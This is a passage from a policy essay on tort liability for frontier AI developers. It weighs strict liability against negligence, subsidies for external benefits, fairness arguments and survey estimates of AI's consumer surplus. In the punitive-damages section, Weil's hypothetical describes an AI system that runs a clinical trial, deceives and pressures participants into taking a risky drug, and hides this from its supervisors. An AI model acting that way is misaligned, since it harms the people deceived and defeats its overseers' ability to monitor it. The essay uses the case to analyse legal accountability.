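| Rule | Net charge per job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $5,000 | Too little blasting |
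| Negligence, with reasonable care | $0 | Too much blasting |
| Strict liability and a $1,000 subsidy | $4,000 | The right amount |

Shavell concludes that external benefits are a reason to add a subsidy, not to give up strict liability. He also mentions a railroad that cannot charge each traveler the full value of the trip. The value it cannot charge for is largely consumer surplus, so his subsidy would cover some benefits to customers as well as those to strangers.

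The subsidy also works in Hylton's model. In the earlier table, strict liability limited the programming tutor to 14 million users in every row. A payment equal to the external benefit ($1, $6 or $10 per user) would raise that to 15, 20 or 24 million users, the best scale in each case.

The government could improve on negligence without measuring the benefit exactly. Each user of the tutor causes $6 of residual harm, which a careful developer does not pay for under negligence. This has the same effect on the product's scale as strict liability with a subsidy of $6 per user. Strict liability with a subsidy would therefore do better than negligence if the government's estimate of the benefit was closer to the true benefit than $6 is. If the true benefit was $10, any subsidy between $6 and $14 would be an improvement.

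Even a rough estimate of the benefits may be hard to make. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* compares two ways of making injurers pay for harm, and the comparison helps explain why. To set an accurate tax in advance, officials need to know everything that significantly affects the expected harm, whereas a court applying strict liability needs to measure only the harm that occurred. A subsidy for expected benefits requires the same kind of advance knowledge as a tax, and no equivalent of a lawsuit provides that information later. A theft victim has a reason to come forward with evidence, but someone whose wallet stayed safe because a former student of the tutor repaired a software flaw will probably never know it.

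### Weil's proposal for AI

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) applies this approach to frontier labs. Weil accepts that taxes work better than liability for climate change, because governments can measure carbon emissions but cannot trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. He expects the opposite with AI, because officials would have trouble pricing the risk of each decision a lab makes, but victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system.

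Weil's proposal in *Your AI Breaks It?* begins with strict liability for training and releasing frontier models, which he compares to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He says that under current law, a developer that runs all the standard safety tests will probably owe nothing if someone gets around its safeguards and uses the model for a massive internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent better safeguards, or to delay the release until someone else did.

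An injury may involve one company that trained a model, another that adapted it for a special purpose and a third that sold it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that victims could sue all three. Companies whose part was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable if they were negligent. In most states, he added, a victim can collect the whole award from one company, which can then seek contributions from the rest.

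Strict liability has less effect on a company that cannot pay damages. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors set aside enough money. The premiums would also make the developer pay for risk before anyone was hurt. An insurer has little reason to charge for harm that nobody can sue over, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance will probably not work this way without liability.

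Some catastrophes would cause more harm than any insurance policy could cover, or would destroy the courts that would have to award damages. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, when a model causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into taking a risky drug, and hides this from its supervisors.

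1. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion.
3. Each participant collects another $20 million, which brings the total to $2.01 billion.

An award of this size fully accounts for the risk only if about 500 such failures reach court for every catastrophe. If only ten do, each award must cover a tenth of the $1 trillion, or $100 billion. Weil said in the AXRP interview that insurance policies now tend to top out at around $10 billion. With that limit, ten warning cases could account for a catastrophe of at most $100 billion, and 1,000 for one of $10 trillion. He acknowledges that punitive damages will not do enough to prevent the worst disasters if warnings are rare.

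Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil expects expert witnesses to disagree sharply about that chance. He thinks rough estimates would be good enough as long as juries did not consistently guess too high or too low, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

The legal obstacles are more serious. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in these cases. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. But courts also hold that the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary ones, and a legislature cannot repeal that limit. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times as large as ordinary ones. Weil has continued to work on this part of the proposal, and his *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*,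 on strict liability and punitive damages, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would apply strict liability to a different set of cases. Manufacturers and the companies that deploy AI systems would pay for all physical injuries arising from the systems' use, regardless of fault.

Weil recommends grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that helps outsiders, especially safety research. A lab that discovers how to make models more reliable also helps its competitors, so it may spend too little on such research even if it pays for all the harm its own models cause. Weil suggests government prizes for major breakthroughs and more support from private donors. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) also considers putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety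 fund.

Weil writes that letting developers escape some of the cost of their risks makes sense on two conditions: full liability would reduce external benefits by more than it would reduce external harm, and the government has no more precise way to reward those benefits. He and Ramakrishnan disagree largely about whether these conditions hold.

### Whether a subsidy can preserve useful abilities

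Ramakrishnan argues that even a generous general subsidy would not stop a strictly liable developer from disabling useful parts of its model. He gives the example of a user who asks for code that could injure someone but probably has an innocent purpose. The developer would have to pay if the user turned out to be malicious, so it would have a strong incentive to make the model refuse.

A hypothetical example shows why the subsidy does not help. Suppose a model can write code that scans a computer network for weak points. Security staff use it to find flaws, and criminals use it to find targets. Each year, this ability earns the developer $1 million, gives outsiders $12 million of benefit and causes $5 million of harm. Society gains a net $8 million, but a strictly liable developer can save $4 million by switching the ability off. A $50 million annual grant for AI development would not change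 this decision, because the developer would receive the grant either way.

The government could instead pay more than $4 million a year specifically for keeping the ability available. Ramakrishnan thinks this subsidy would require great expertise to run. General-purpose models have a vast and unpredictable range of uses, and officials would have to decide which abilities to support and in what circumstances. He doubts that governments could manage this even for an established technology like cars.

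Strict liability would make part of the task easier. Suppose the government paid developers a fixed amount for each scan, based on the average benefit to outsiders. The developer would still owe damages if a criminal misused the code, so it would have a reason to turn away suspicious users without government instructions. Officials would need to know only that average. But they would need a similar figure for every other ability that developers might disable, and they would have to prevent companies from running pointless scans to collect payments.

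A negligence rule also requires this knowledge. To decide whether it was reasonable to leave the scanning ability switched on, a jury would have to compare the same $12 million of benefit with the $5 million of harm. But a jury considers only the abilities that lead to lawsuits, and does so after an injury has shown how at least one of them can go wrong, while an agency would have to set many of its payments in advance. Ramakrishnan also concedes that developers might disable useful abilities under negligence, since lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes.

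Ramakrishnan considers having the government wait for a lawsuit and then reimburse the developer for some of the damages, which would avoid setting payments in advance. He objects that this would amount to a public compensation scheme for people injured by AI, and that it would be wasteful to make them win a lawsuit before the government paid. He also sees no obvious reason to limit such a scheme to injuries caused by AI. A legislature might adopt one as part of broader economic reforms, but he thinks it probably should not be attached to tort law.

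### What to do without a subsidy

Ramakrishnan also objects that no targeted subsidy is likely to become law soon. Until one does, he argues, courts that care about incentives have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities that create large external benefits.

Weil replies that Congress has already set aside billions of dollars in subsidies. People can dispute whether this money goes to the right projects, but he thinks that because it exists, there is no need to support AI by letting developers avoid the cost of their risks. The subsidies show that Congress is willing to support innovation in general, but a general research subsidy would not give a developer a reason to leave network scanning switched on, so the objection about particular abilities remains unanswered.

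The strength of Ramakrishnan's objection also depends on who chooses the rule. A judge cannot create a subsidy and has to choose the best rule without one, but a legislature considering strict liability can include a subsidy in the same bill. Weil's proposal is therefore better suited to a legislature than to a court acting alone. Weil himself would prefer legislation, partly because it could establish what developers will owe before the first major case.

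Shavell admits that without a subsidy, neither strict liability nor negligence produces the ideal level of activity, and that the better rule depends partly on the sizes of the harms and benefits, as in Hylton's model. In Shavell's blasting example, strict liability alone comes closer to the ideal than negligence does, so the absence of a subsidy does not by itself favor negligence. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence also requires the external benefits of AI to be large compared with the harm that remains after reasonable care.

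This comparison covers only the scale of an activity. Whatever the size of the external benefit, strict liability would still encourage precautions that courts cannot observe, such as following up an odd test result. But it would also encourage developers to disable abilities like network scanning. If there were no subsidy, a court would also have to weigh these effects.

### Payments that already exist

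Governments already reward innovation in several ways, so reducing developers' liability could pay them a second time for the same benefit. The oldest of these rewards, the patent, gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for about twenty years. Because competitors can't legally copy the invention during that time, the inventor can charge more for it or sell licenses to other companies.

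Lee (2022), in *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry*, points out that patents do almost nothing about the harm inventions cause. He contrasts patent owners with landowners, who can exclude trespassers but also have a duty not to pollute their neighbors' property unreasonably. A patent lets its owner exclude competitors without imposing a similar duty to the people the invention hurts. Lee proposes that inventors of certain technologies disclose possible harms when they apply for a patent, but he expects most of the correction to come from outside patent law, including from tort liability. If he is right, reducing AI developers' liability would weaken one of the main checks on harm from inventions for which patents already reward them.

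Patents cover only part of the uncaptured benefit, however. They help an inventor collect more from customers and competitors, but the inventor cannot charge a stranger whose data stayed safe because of the invention. Patents also do little for a developer that gives its model away.

Tax credits reward spending on research. Under the simplified version of the federal research credit, a company can generally claim 14% of its qualifying research costs above half of its average for the previous three years. These costs include researchers' wages and some rented computing. A lab that averaged $2 billion a year and then spent $5 billion could claim 14% of $4 billion, or $560 million. A lab without taxable profits would usually have to save the credit for a later year.

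The size of the credit does not depend on how much the research helps anyone. A company that spends $100 million on a tool for diagnosing rare diseases gets the same credit as one that spends $100 million on a novelty chatbot. The credit may therefore exceed the chatbot's external benefit but cover only a small part of the diagnostic tool's.

Public research money works differently, because much of it goes to universities rather than frontier labs. The labs still gain from it when they use published results or hire researchers who trained at public expense. They do not fully pay for these external benefits, which complicates the claim that the imbalance always disadvantages them.

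An offset based on the whole uncaptured benefit would be too large, because it would ignore the support developers already get from patents, tax credits and publicly funded research. That support may not be enough, but a court or legislature would have to subtract it before deciding what remained unpaid, and the answer would differ between developers. A profitable lab can use both patents and tax credits, while a university that releases free models earns little from patents on them and usually owes no income tax for a credit to reduce.

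## The case that benefits to others cannot settle a debt to the person harmed

Grants and tax credits can make up some of what a developer fails to collect, but they do not justify using other people's gains to reduce the developer's debt to the owner of the emptied wallet. The developer also has a fairness complaint, because it pays for all the harm its programming tutor causes and receives only a fifth of the benefit.

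### A debt between two people

Coleman's objection to Porat rested on corrective justice, the view that a wrongdoer must repair the wrong done to the victim. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, takes four elements from Coleman's version: the loss comes from human action rather than something like a flood, the remedy is repair, the loss is wrongful, and the victim's claim is against the person responsible for the wrong rather than the world at large.

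The last element excludes gains to third parties. If a developer that carelessly left out a filter could subtract the learners' gains from what it owes the wallet's owner, the owner would in effect be paying for other people's lessons.

This argument applies only to victims of a wrong, so most corrective justice theorists prefer negligence to strict liability. Some regard an injury caused by careful conduct as a misfortune, like storm damage. Others argue that nearly every accident results from what both people were doing, so nobody can attribute it to one of them without asking who was at fault. On either view, a careful developer owes nothing, even if its product is useless.

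Benefits to others can still affect whether the defendant did anything wrong. As in *Cooley*, a court may find that the defendant was not careless because of those benefits, in which case the victim has no claim and there are no damages to reduce.

### The ship and the dock

A justified choice can still create a debt. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm hit. By 10 p.m. the wind had reached 50 miles an hour, and no tug could come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope that broke or wore through, sometimes with a larger one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage.

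In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently in staying at the dock. It made the shipowner pay anyway, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he is able. Wonnell (1998), in the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, describes this as an incomplete privilege, meaning that the emergency entitled the shipowner to use the dock but not to use it for free.

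*Vincent* shows that good reasons for an act do not always cancel the debt it creates. But it does not fully answer the developer's argument, because the shipowner was paying to save its own ship, while the developer complains that most of the gains went to other people. The court also drew a more useful comparison to a government, which may take private property to meet a public need but has to compensate the owner. If the *Reynolds* had been carrying medicine for the people of Duluth, the shipowner might fairly have asked the city to share the $500, but the dock's owners would still have been entitled to all of it.

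The ruling also has a limit that helps developers, because the court said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. A theft by someone who misuses a programming tutor is closer to that accident than to the crew's choice. A better parallel to that choice is a developer that gives everyone a model for finding software flaws, knowing that attackers will use it against some clinics, because a quick release will protect many others. Even that developer does not know which clinics will suffer, whereas the crew knew which dock was at risk.

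Two judges dissented, arguing that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storm damage that care could not have prevented. Their reasoning would apply more easily to a developer's customers than to strangers, who have no contract with the developer.

### Risks that run one way

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, explains *Vincent* by comparing the risks each side imposed on the other. He argues that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, which are greater in degree and different in order from those the victim imposed in return. A ship tied up in a storm endangers the dock much more than the dock endangers the ship. If two captains tied their ships to the same buoy, the risks would be reciprocal, and neither would owe the other for ordinary damage.

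The social value of the risky activity is irrelevant to this test. Fletcher contrasts it with what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, under which victims must bear the cost of any risk that brings society a net benefit. A homeowner under a flight path may gain a great deal from air travel. If a plane crashes into the house, Fletcher would still have the plane's owner pay, because houses pose no comparable danger to planes. Two pilots who collide have no such claim on each other unless one of them was negligent.

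Fletcher's test therefore separates the two kinds of compensation that Earl combined in *Losee v. Buchanan*. Sharing in the general good does not make a risk reciprocal. The wallet's owner may use safer software because of the tutor, but poses no similar risk to the tutor's developer. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) reports that Fletcher would have manufacturers pay bystanders hurt by the use of their products.

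Fletcher allows defendants an excuse when they could not have known about the risk, since it may be unfair to single them out. A lab might therefore escape liability if its model had a dangerous ability that no test could have revealed. This excuse depends on what the lab could have known and avoided, so a lab whose model benefited nobody could use it too.

The test becomes harder to apply as AI spreads. Fletcher measures some risks against what is normal in the whole community and others against what is normal within an activity, such as driving. If nearly everyone sends AI agents onto the internet, users may come to impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do. But the lab that trains the model would still impose a risk on millions of people who impose no comparable risk on it.

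### Sharing the cost among those who gain

Keating thinks tort law should mainly distribute the benefits and burdens of risky activities fairly. He asks what terms free and equal people would accept, knowing that each of them wants both the freedom to act and security from injury. He answers that those who receive the benefits should also bear the burdens, ideally in proportion. On this view, it is unfair for a business to keep the gains from its activity while leaving strangers with the injuries it causes, or to concentrate the burdens of a widely beneficial activity on a few people.

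This reasoning supports enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the accidents characteristic of its activities even if it was careful. Judges have often defended the rule in similar terms. In a 1982 New Jersey case that Keating quotes, the court said manufacturers and distributors who profit from selling a product should share its accident costs with the buyers who profit from using it.

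Fletcher and the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib object that spreading losses is a matter of distributive justice, which they think does not belong in tort law. Fletcher argues that liability must depend on what people have done, not on who they are. Keating agrees, but replies that enterprise liability meets this condition because it depends on what the business has done.

Keating's principle is harder to apply when the business receives only a small part of the benefit. The tutor in the first example earns its developer $20 million, gives other people $80 million of benefit and causes $30 million of harm. Suppose $50 million of the benefit to others goes to customers and $30 million to outsiders. The harm is 30% of the total benefit, so dividing the cost in strict proportion to benefit would take 30% of each group's gain.

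| Net position, in millions | Before anyone pays for the harm | Developer pays for all of it | Developer gets an 80% discount | Everyone who gains pays 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 | −$10 | $14 | $14 |
| Customers | $50 | $50 | $50 | $35 |
| Outsiders who benefit | $30 | $30 | $30 | $21 |
| Victims | −$30 | $0 | −$24 | $0 |

The developer can use Keating's principle to argue that $30 million is more than its share, but it ends up with $14 million under either of the last two arrangements. The discount leaves $24 million of harm with the victims, the people Keating most wants to protect, while customers and outsiders keep everything they gained. His principle is therefore a better argument for asking those groups to help than for paying the victims less.

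To spread the cost, the developer could compensate the victims in full, recover $15 million from customers through higher prices and receive $9 million from taxpayers on behalf of the outsiders. A no-fault fund supported by a levy on users could do something similar. Neither would match the proportions exactly. A higher price takes as much from a learner who gained $10 as from one who gained $280, and the learner who gained less may stop using the tutor. If the developer offers its model for free, it has no price to raise.

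If nobody sets up such an arrangement, either the developer or the victims will bear more than a proportional share. Keating objects to leaving strangers with the costs, which favors putting the excess on the developer. But a developer that would lose $10 million a year can fairly say this isn't proportional either.

### Why the law charges for harms but rarely pays for benefits

The developer's complaint also draws on a real asymmetry in the law. People often have to pay for harm they cause without permission, but they can seldom charge for a benefit nobody requested. Porat, in *Private Production of Public Goods*, imagines a landowner who could construct a building for 15 that would be worth 10 to the owner and 10 to the neighbors. If the neighbors refuse to contribute, the owner will not build, and society loses a net gain of 5.

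The law makes some exceptions. A co-owner who repairs shared property can generally bill the other owners, and an heir whose lawsuit enlarges an estate can sometimes make the other heirs share the legal costs. But these payments, like the fee a doctor collects for treating an unconscious stranger, are usually based on the cost of the help rather than its full value. Wonnell points out that the doctor can collect a fee even if the treatment fails, but not the value of the patient's life if it succeeds. A developer that wants credit for the whole benefit it creates is asking for more than the doctor gets.

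Porat's explanation of the asymmetry begins with consent. If a company needed permission from each of 1,000 people it might injure, any one of them could block a worthwhile activity or demand a huge payment. The law therefore lets the company take the risk without asking and often makes it pay for any harm afterward. Someone who creates benefits does not need permission, so a neighbor who refuses to contribute withholds only one share of the cost. Such a refusal can stop a good project, but Porat considers it less serious than a veto.

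This weakens the claim that the asymmetry is unfair to developers. A lab has the valuable freedom to release a model without negotiating with everyone the model might hurt. The wallet's owner had no chance to refuse the risk, and a claim for damages partly makes up for that. The lab gives up nothing similar when it creates a benefit.

Other explanations concern how hard it would be to run a system of payments for benefits. Porat reports that the legal scholar Saul Levmore emphasizes how hard benefits are to value. People who receive benefits also have a reason to hide them. Dari-Mattiacci's *Negative liability* (2009) attributes the asymmetry to problems of intent, incentives and evidence. In an earlier version, he noted that the threat of damages for negligence can work without anyone paying, because people who take care in response owe nothing. A reward would require a payment each time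 someone created a benefit.

Paying for every benefit would also invite abuse. Bar-Gill and Bebchuk (2007), in *Consent and Exchange*, argue that a broad right to charge for benefits would give sellers something like a put option, the right to sell at a set price whether or not the buyer wants to buy. For example, a company could add AI summaries to everyone's e-mail and sue for whatever a court thought they were worth. It could do this only when it expected the court to overestimate their value, so the rule would favor sellers even if courts were right on average.

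The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz finds the economic explanations unsatisfying. In *Two Models of Tort (and Takings)* (2006), he observes that a benefit its creator cannot capture is as inefficient as a harm its creator does not pay for. If tort law existed to make people account for their effects on others, there should be an equally large body of law for recovering benefits. He concludes that tort law responds to harms, which he distinguishes from costs.

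In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives a moral argument against charging for unrequested benefits. In his example, residents of a neighborhood set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone else for a day. One resident never agreed to the plan but has enjoyed listening from a window. Nozick denies that this resident has to take a turn. Yet Keating notes that the same book allows for enterprise liability, so Nozick did not think that paying for harm and charging for benefits had to go together.

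Weinrib reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Doyle (2012), he thinks a person must pay for a benefit only if the giver did not intend it as a gift and the recipient accepted it on that understanding. A developer that gives its model away may fail the first condition. Someone whose data stays safe because the tutor's former student fixed a flaw has probably never heard of the tutor, and so has not accepted anything from its developer.

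Porat thinks the law goes too far in refusing payment. Governments already tax people for benefits they did not individually request. If one resident hires a security patrol and the neighbors' insurance premiums fall, Porat thinks charging the neighbors less than they saved poses little threat to their freedom. He would allow such claims when bargaining is impractical, neither the market nor the government will provide the benefit, and courts can value it and collect payment cheaply. Each recipient would owe at most a share of the reasonable costs or the undisputed benefit, whichever is lower.

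Few AI developers would meet these conditions. Porat would not allow a claim against thousands of neighbors whose benefits were small and varied, and a popular model has millions of users. He would also reject a claim by a shopping mall owner who could expect enough profit to build the mall anyway. Most importantly, he would not let people collect for benefits they create without paying for significant harm they cause to others. Even a critic of the asymmetry would therefore expect a developer to deal with the harm before charging anyone for the benefits.

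An offset would also be unfair to developers who cause no harm. Porat and Posner warn that incentives suffer when a wrongdoer can deduct benefits from damages but a person who only helps others cannot collect anything. Suppose two labs each create $50 million in benefits they are not paid for, and one of them also causes $30 million of harm. A full offset would save that lab $30 million and give the harmless lab nothing.

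### Unfairness to the careful developer

Some opponents of strict liability for advanced AI make a different fairness claim, based mainly on the care a developer takes. They consider it unfair to make a developer pay regardless of the steps it took to make its model safe, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave once other companies and users have it, and because the technology may bring society great benefits. They point out that in most countries, an employer accused of unintentional discrimination can try to justify its policy before a court decides whether it is liable.

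One reply is that if nobody knows how to make these systems safe, that is a reason not to build them. Another is that every rule leaves someone with an undeserved cost. Strict liability can burden a careful developer, while negligence and immunity can leave the loss with an innocent victim. If potential victims have to insure themselves, they pay for a risk that someone else created. If the government compensates victims, taxpayers pay. Opponents of strict liability therefore have to show that burdening a careful developer is worse than burdening an innocent victim.

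They answer that a fault rule at least takes the circumstances into account. They would make it less harsh on victims by requiring the developer to prove that it had been careful. This helps when the facts are in the developer's files. But a court applying the rule examines the developer's circumstances more closely than the victim's, and the owner of the wallet may have been just as careful as the developer.

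A fault rule may also fail when losses are small. The owner will not sue over a $50,000 loss if challenging the developer's evidence would require spending $200,000 on experts. For such losses, the practical choice may be between strict liability and near-immunity. A careful developer can still reasonably object to paying under strict liability, but near-immunity would also protect careless developers.

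### Victims who share in the benefits

The fairness claim is stronger when the person harmed also stood to gain. Suppose a million people use the tutor, each gains $280, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50,000 because of a mistake that reasonable care could not prevent. The expected loss is 50 cents per person. Well-informed users might give up the right to sue over such mistakes for a lower price, since they could insure themselves or accept the risk.

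That reasoning depends on what users would accept before anyone knows who will be hurt. Afterward, about ten of them have each gained $280 and lost $50,000. Subtracting that gain would lower each award only to $49,720. A much larger reduction would charge the injured users for benefits that went to everyone else. Under Keating's principle, the developer and the million users would share the $500,000 in losses, so each user, injured or not, would contribute at most 50 cents.

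The owner of the wallet may gain a little from the tutor, perhaps $10 a year from safer software. But millions of others get the same benefit without paying for it, so it would be arbitrary to charge the owner for it because a thief chose that wallet. The owner also had no chance to trade the right to sue for a lower price. If a stranger who gained nothing sues, the developer can still argue that it was careful, but not that the stranger has already received something in return.

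Medical diagnosis may be the strongest example in favor of reducing a developer's liability, even though patients often do not choose the software. Suppose doctors miss a dangerous disease in 10 of every 1,000 patients who have it, and an AI tool lowers that to 6. If the developer would withdraw the tool rather than pay for those 6 errors, patients who did not yet know their own results would have good reason to excuse a careful developer from paying. They would have no such reason to excuse a developer that could have cut the number to 3 with an inexpensive test but did not.

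## How much benefit AI developers fail to capture, and how much harm they fail to bear

The only good reason patients had to excuse the careful developer of a diagnostic tool was that it would otherwise have withdrawn the tool. Whether a developer would withdraw a product depends partly on how much of the product's value it collects. Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who never pay for them. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers "largely capture the benefits" of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk.

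Part of this disagreement is about whose gains count as uncaptured. Weil groups customers with developers, so a very large consumer surplus would be consistent with both positions. The two positions conflict mainly over gains to people who have no dealings with the developer.

### Which gains could justify an offset

Consumer surplus is a weak reason to leave injured third parties uncompensated, because the customers who receive it can help pay for the harm through higher prices. It matters more when the developer has to charge everyone the same price or nothing, because the developer may then abandon a product that some users would have paid much more to keep.

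Other gains go to competitors. When a lab finds a cheaper way to train models, its rivals can often copy it. A discount on damages would be a poor substitute for the prizes and subsidies that Weil recommends for safety research, because the discount would depend on how many people the lab had injured rather than on what its competitors had learned from it.

The best economic argument for reducing developers' liability is that their models also benefit people who aren't their customers. A developer cannot charge these people, so it may ignore them when it decides which abilities to disable. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fixing them protects almost everyone who owns a computer. Economists have measured this kind of benefit less than any other.

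### What innovators kept in the past

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators in American business had kept only about 2.2% of the gains they created since the Second World War. He made this estimate while examining the stock market boom of the late 1990s. He calculated that if new technology companies could keep 90% of the gains they created, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which was close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000.

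That figure combines two estimates. Innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain as extra profit, and this profit then shrinks by about 20% a year. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor makes $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while society still saves $100 a year. With future gains discounted at 9% a year, the inventor's profits are worth about $26 today and the total savings about $1,211, so the inventor's share is 2.2%.

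Three features of the estimate limit its use in the debate about AI.

- It counts only profits above a normal return on investment. An innovator that keeps 2% of the gains may still have a healthy business, so a low share doesn't show that the innovator is close to giving up.
- It covers the whole economy. If a low share justified an offset, makers of refrigerators and cars could claim one too.
- It does not separate customers from strangers. Much of the other 98% probably reached people as lower prices on things they bought.

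*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, separated two effects of a company's research on other companies. Companies that work on similar technology learn from it, and companies that sell similar products lose customers because of it. The paper used patents to measure technological similarity, and sales in different industries to measure competition. Among American companies, the benefits of learning outweighed the lost business, and society's return on research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

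That gap is much smaller than Nordhaus's, partly because the study mainly measures effects on other companies rather than everything consumers gain. Neither estimate gives the share of benefits that goes to strangers.

### What chatbot users say they would lose

The best estimates for AI come from surveys of its users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person considered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate a demand curve and calculate the average value per user.

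In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month, which gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports an annual surplus of $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% in a year. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth over those months came from new users.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. The median user would have given up the tools for $11.40 a month. If everyone valued them that little, the total in March would have been about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. But 12% of users refused even $500. The researchers did not count any value above $500, which may make their total too low.

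Other features of the survey could make the total too high. Nobody actually had to give up a chatbot, and people often demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. A user who wants $500 to give up chatbots for a month might pay only $50 to keep them, so a developer could collect at most $50 from that user to help cover the cost of lawsuits.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. On those figures, revenue is less than 8% of the two combined. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), gave a similar ratio for 2024, with $97 billion of surplus and about $7 billion of American revenue.

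The comparison is out of date because the $14.2 billion comes from a forecast published in July 2025, and Anthropic alone took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of that came from charges for the amount of data its models processed, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Much of this revenue therefore comes from uses that a survey of individual chatbot users does not directly measure. Nobody has published a similar estimate of what businesses gain beyond what they pay.

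Revenue also overstates what a lab keeps. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A lab can therefore collect a large part of a model's value from customers and then pay most of it to the companies that supply its computing.

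The $183 billion is a survey-based estimate of what AI is worth to the people who use it. It includes no external benefits, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly leave out effects on everyone else, good or bad. The figure is strong evidence that developers don't capture all the benefits they create, but it doesn't show that third parties gain more from AI than they lose.

### Falling prices

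Price data also suggest that much of the benefit goes to users. The research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of AI performance fell about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

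The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of about 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. This resembles the shrinking profits in Nordhaus's estimate.

But a lab's profit does not necessarily fall when its price does. If its cost per question drops from 20 cents to 2 cents and its price drops from 30 cents to 3 cents, it still keeps a third of what it charges, and it may sell many more answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to cheaper hardware, better algorithms, and economic forces such as competition. Users gain in each case, but only competition forces the lab to give up profit it could otherwise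 have kept.

Investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices. A reader commented on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies sell at a loss to win users, so their prices understate the cost. If that is right, investors are funding some of today's consumer surplus in the hope of earning the money back later. That part of the surplus is a weak reason to reduce a company's liability, because the company chose to charge less than it could have.

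### What one release adds

The survey asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once, which no liability rule now under discussion would cause. A rule may lead a lab to delay, restrict or cancel a model, so the relevant benefit is what people would lose as a result. That loss may be very small if a competitor is about to offer something similar.

Suppose a lab releases a programming tutor that each year earns the lab $20 million, gives everyone else $80 million of benefit and causes $5 million of harm to strangers. A rival is ready to release an identical tutor three months later. Whichever lab releases its tutor first gets the whole market, and a better product replaces the tutor after three years.

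| Over three years | Total from the first lab's tutor | Added by having it three months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $60 million | $5 million |
| Benefit to everyone else | $240 million | $20 million |
| Harm to strangers | $15 million | $1.25 million |

By the usual calculation, the lab captures $60 million of the $300 million benefit, or a fifth. But its release added only $25 million of benefit, because the rival would have provided the rest. Of the lab's earnings, $55 million came at the rival's expense. The lab therefore earned more than twice the benefit it added, so the complaint about uncaptured benefit no longer applies to it.

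The release also added only $1.25 million of harm, while a fully liable lab would pay $15 million. The rival would have owed the other $13.75 million if it had served the market, so the gap does not show that full liability overcharges the industry. The first lab takes over the rival's liabilities along with its customers, so any calculation that uses the marginal figure for either harm or benefit should use it for both.

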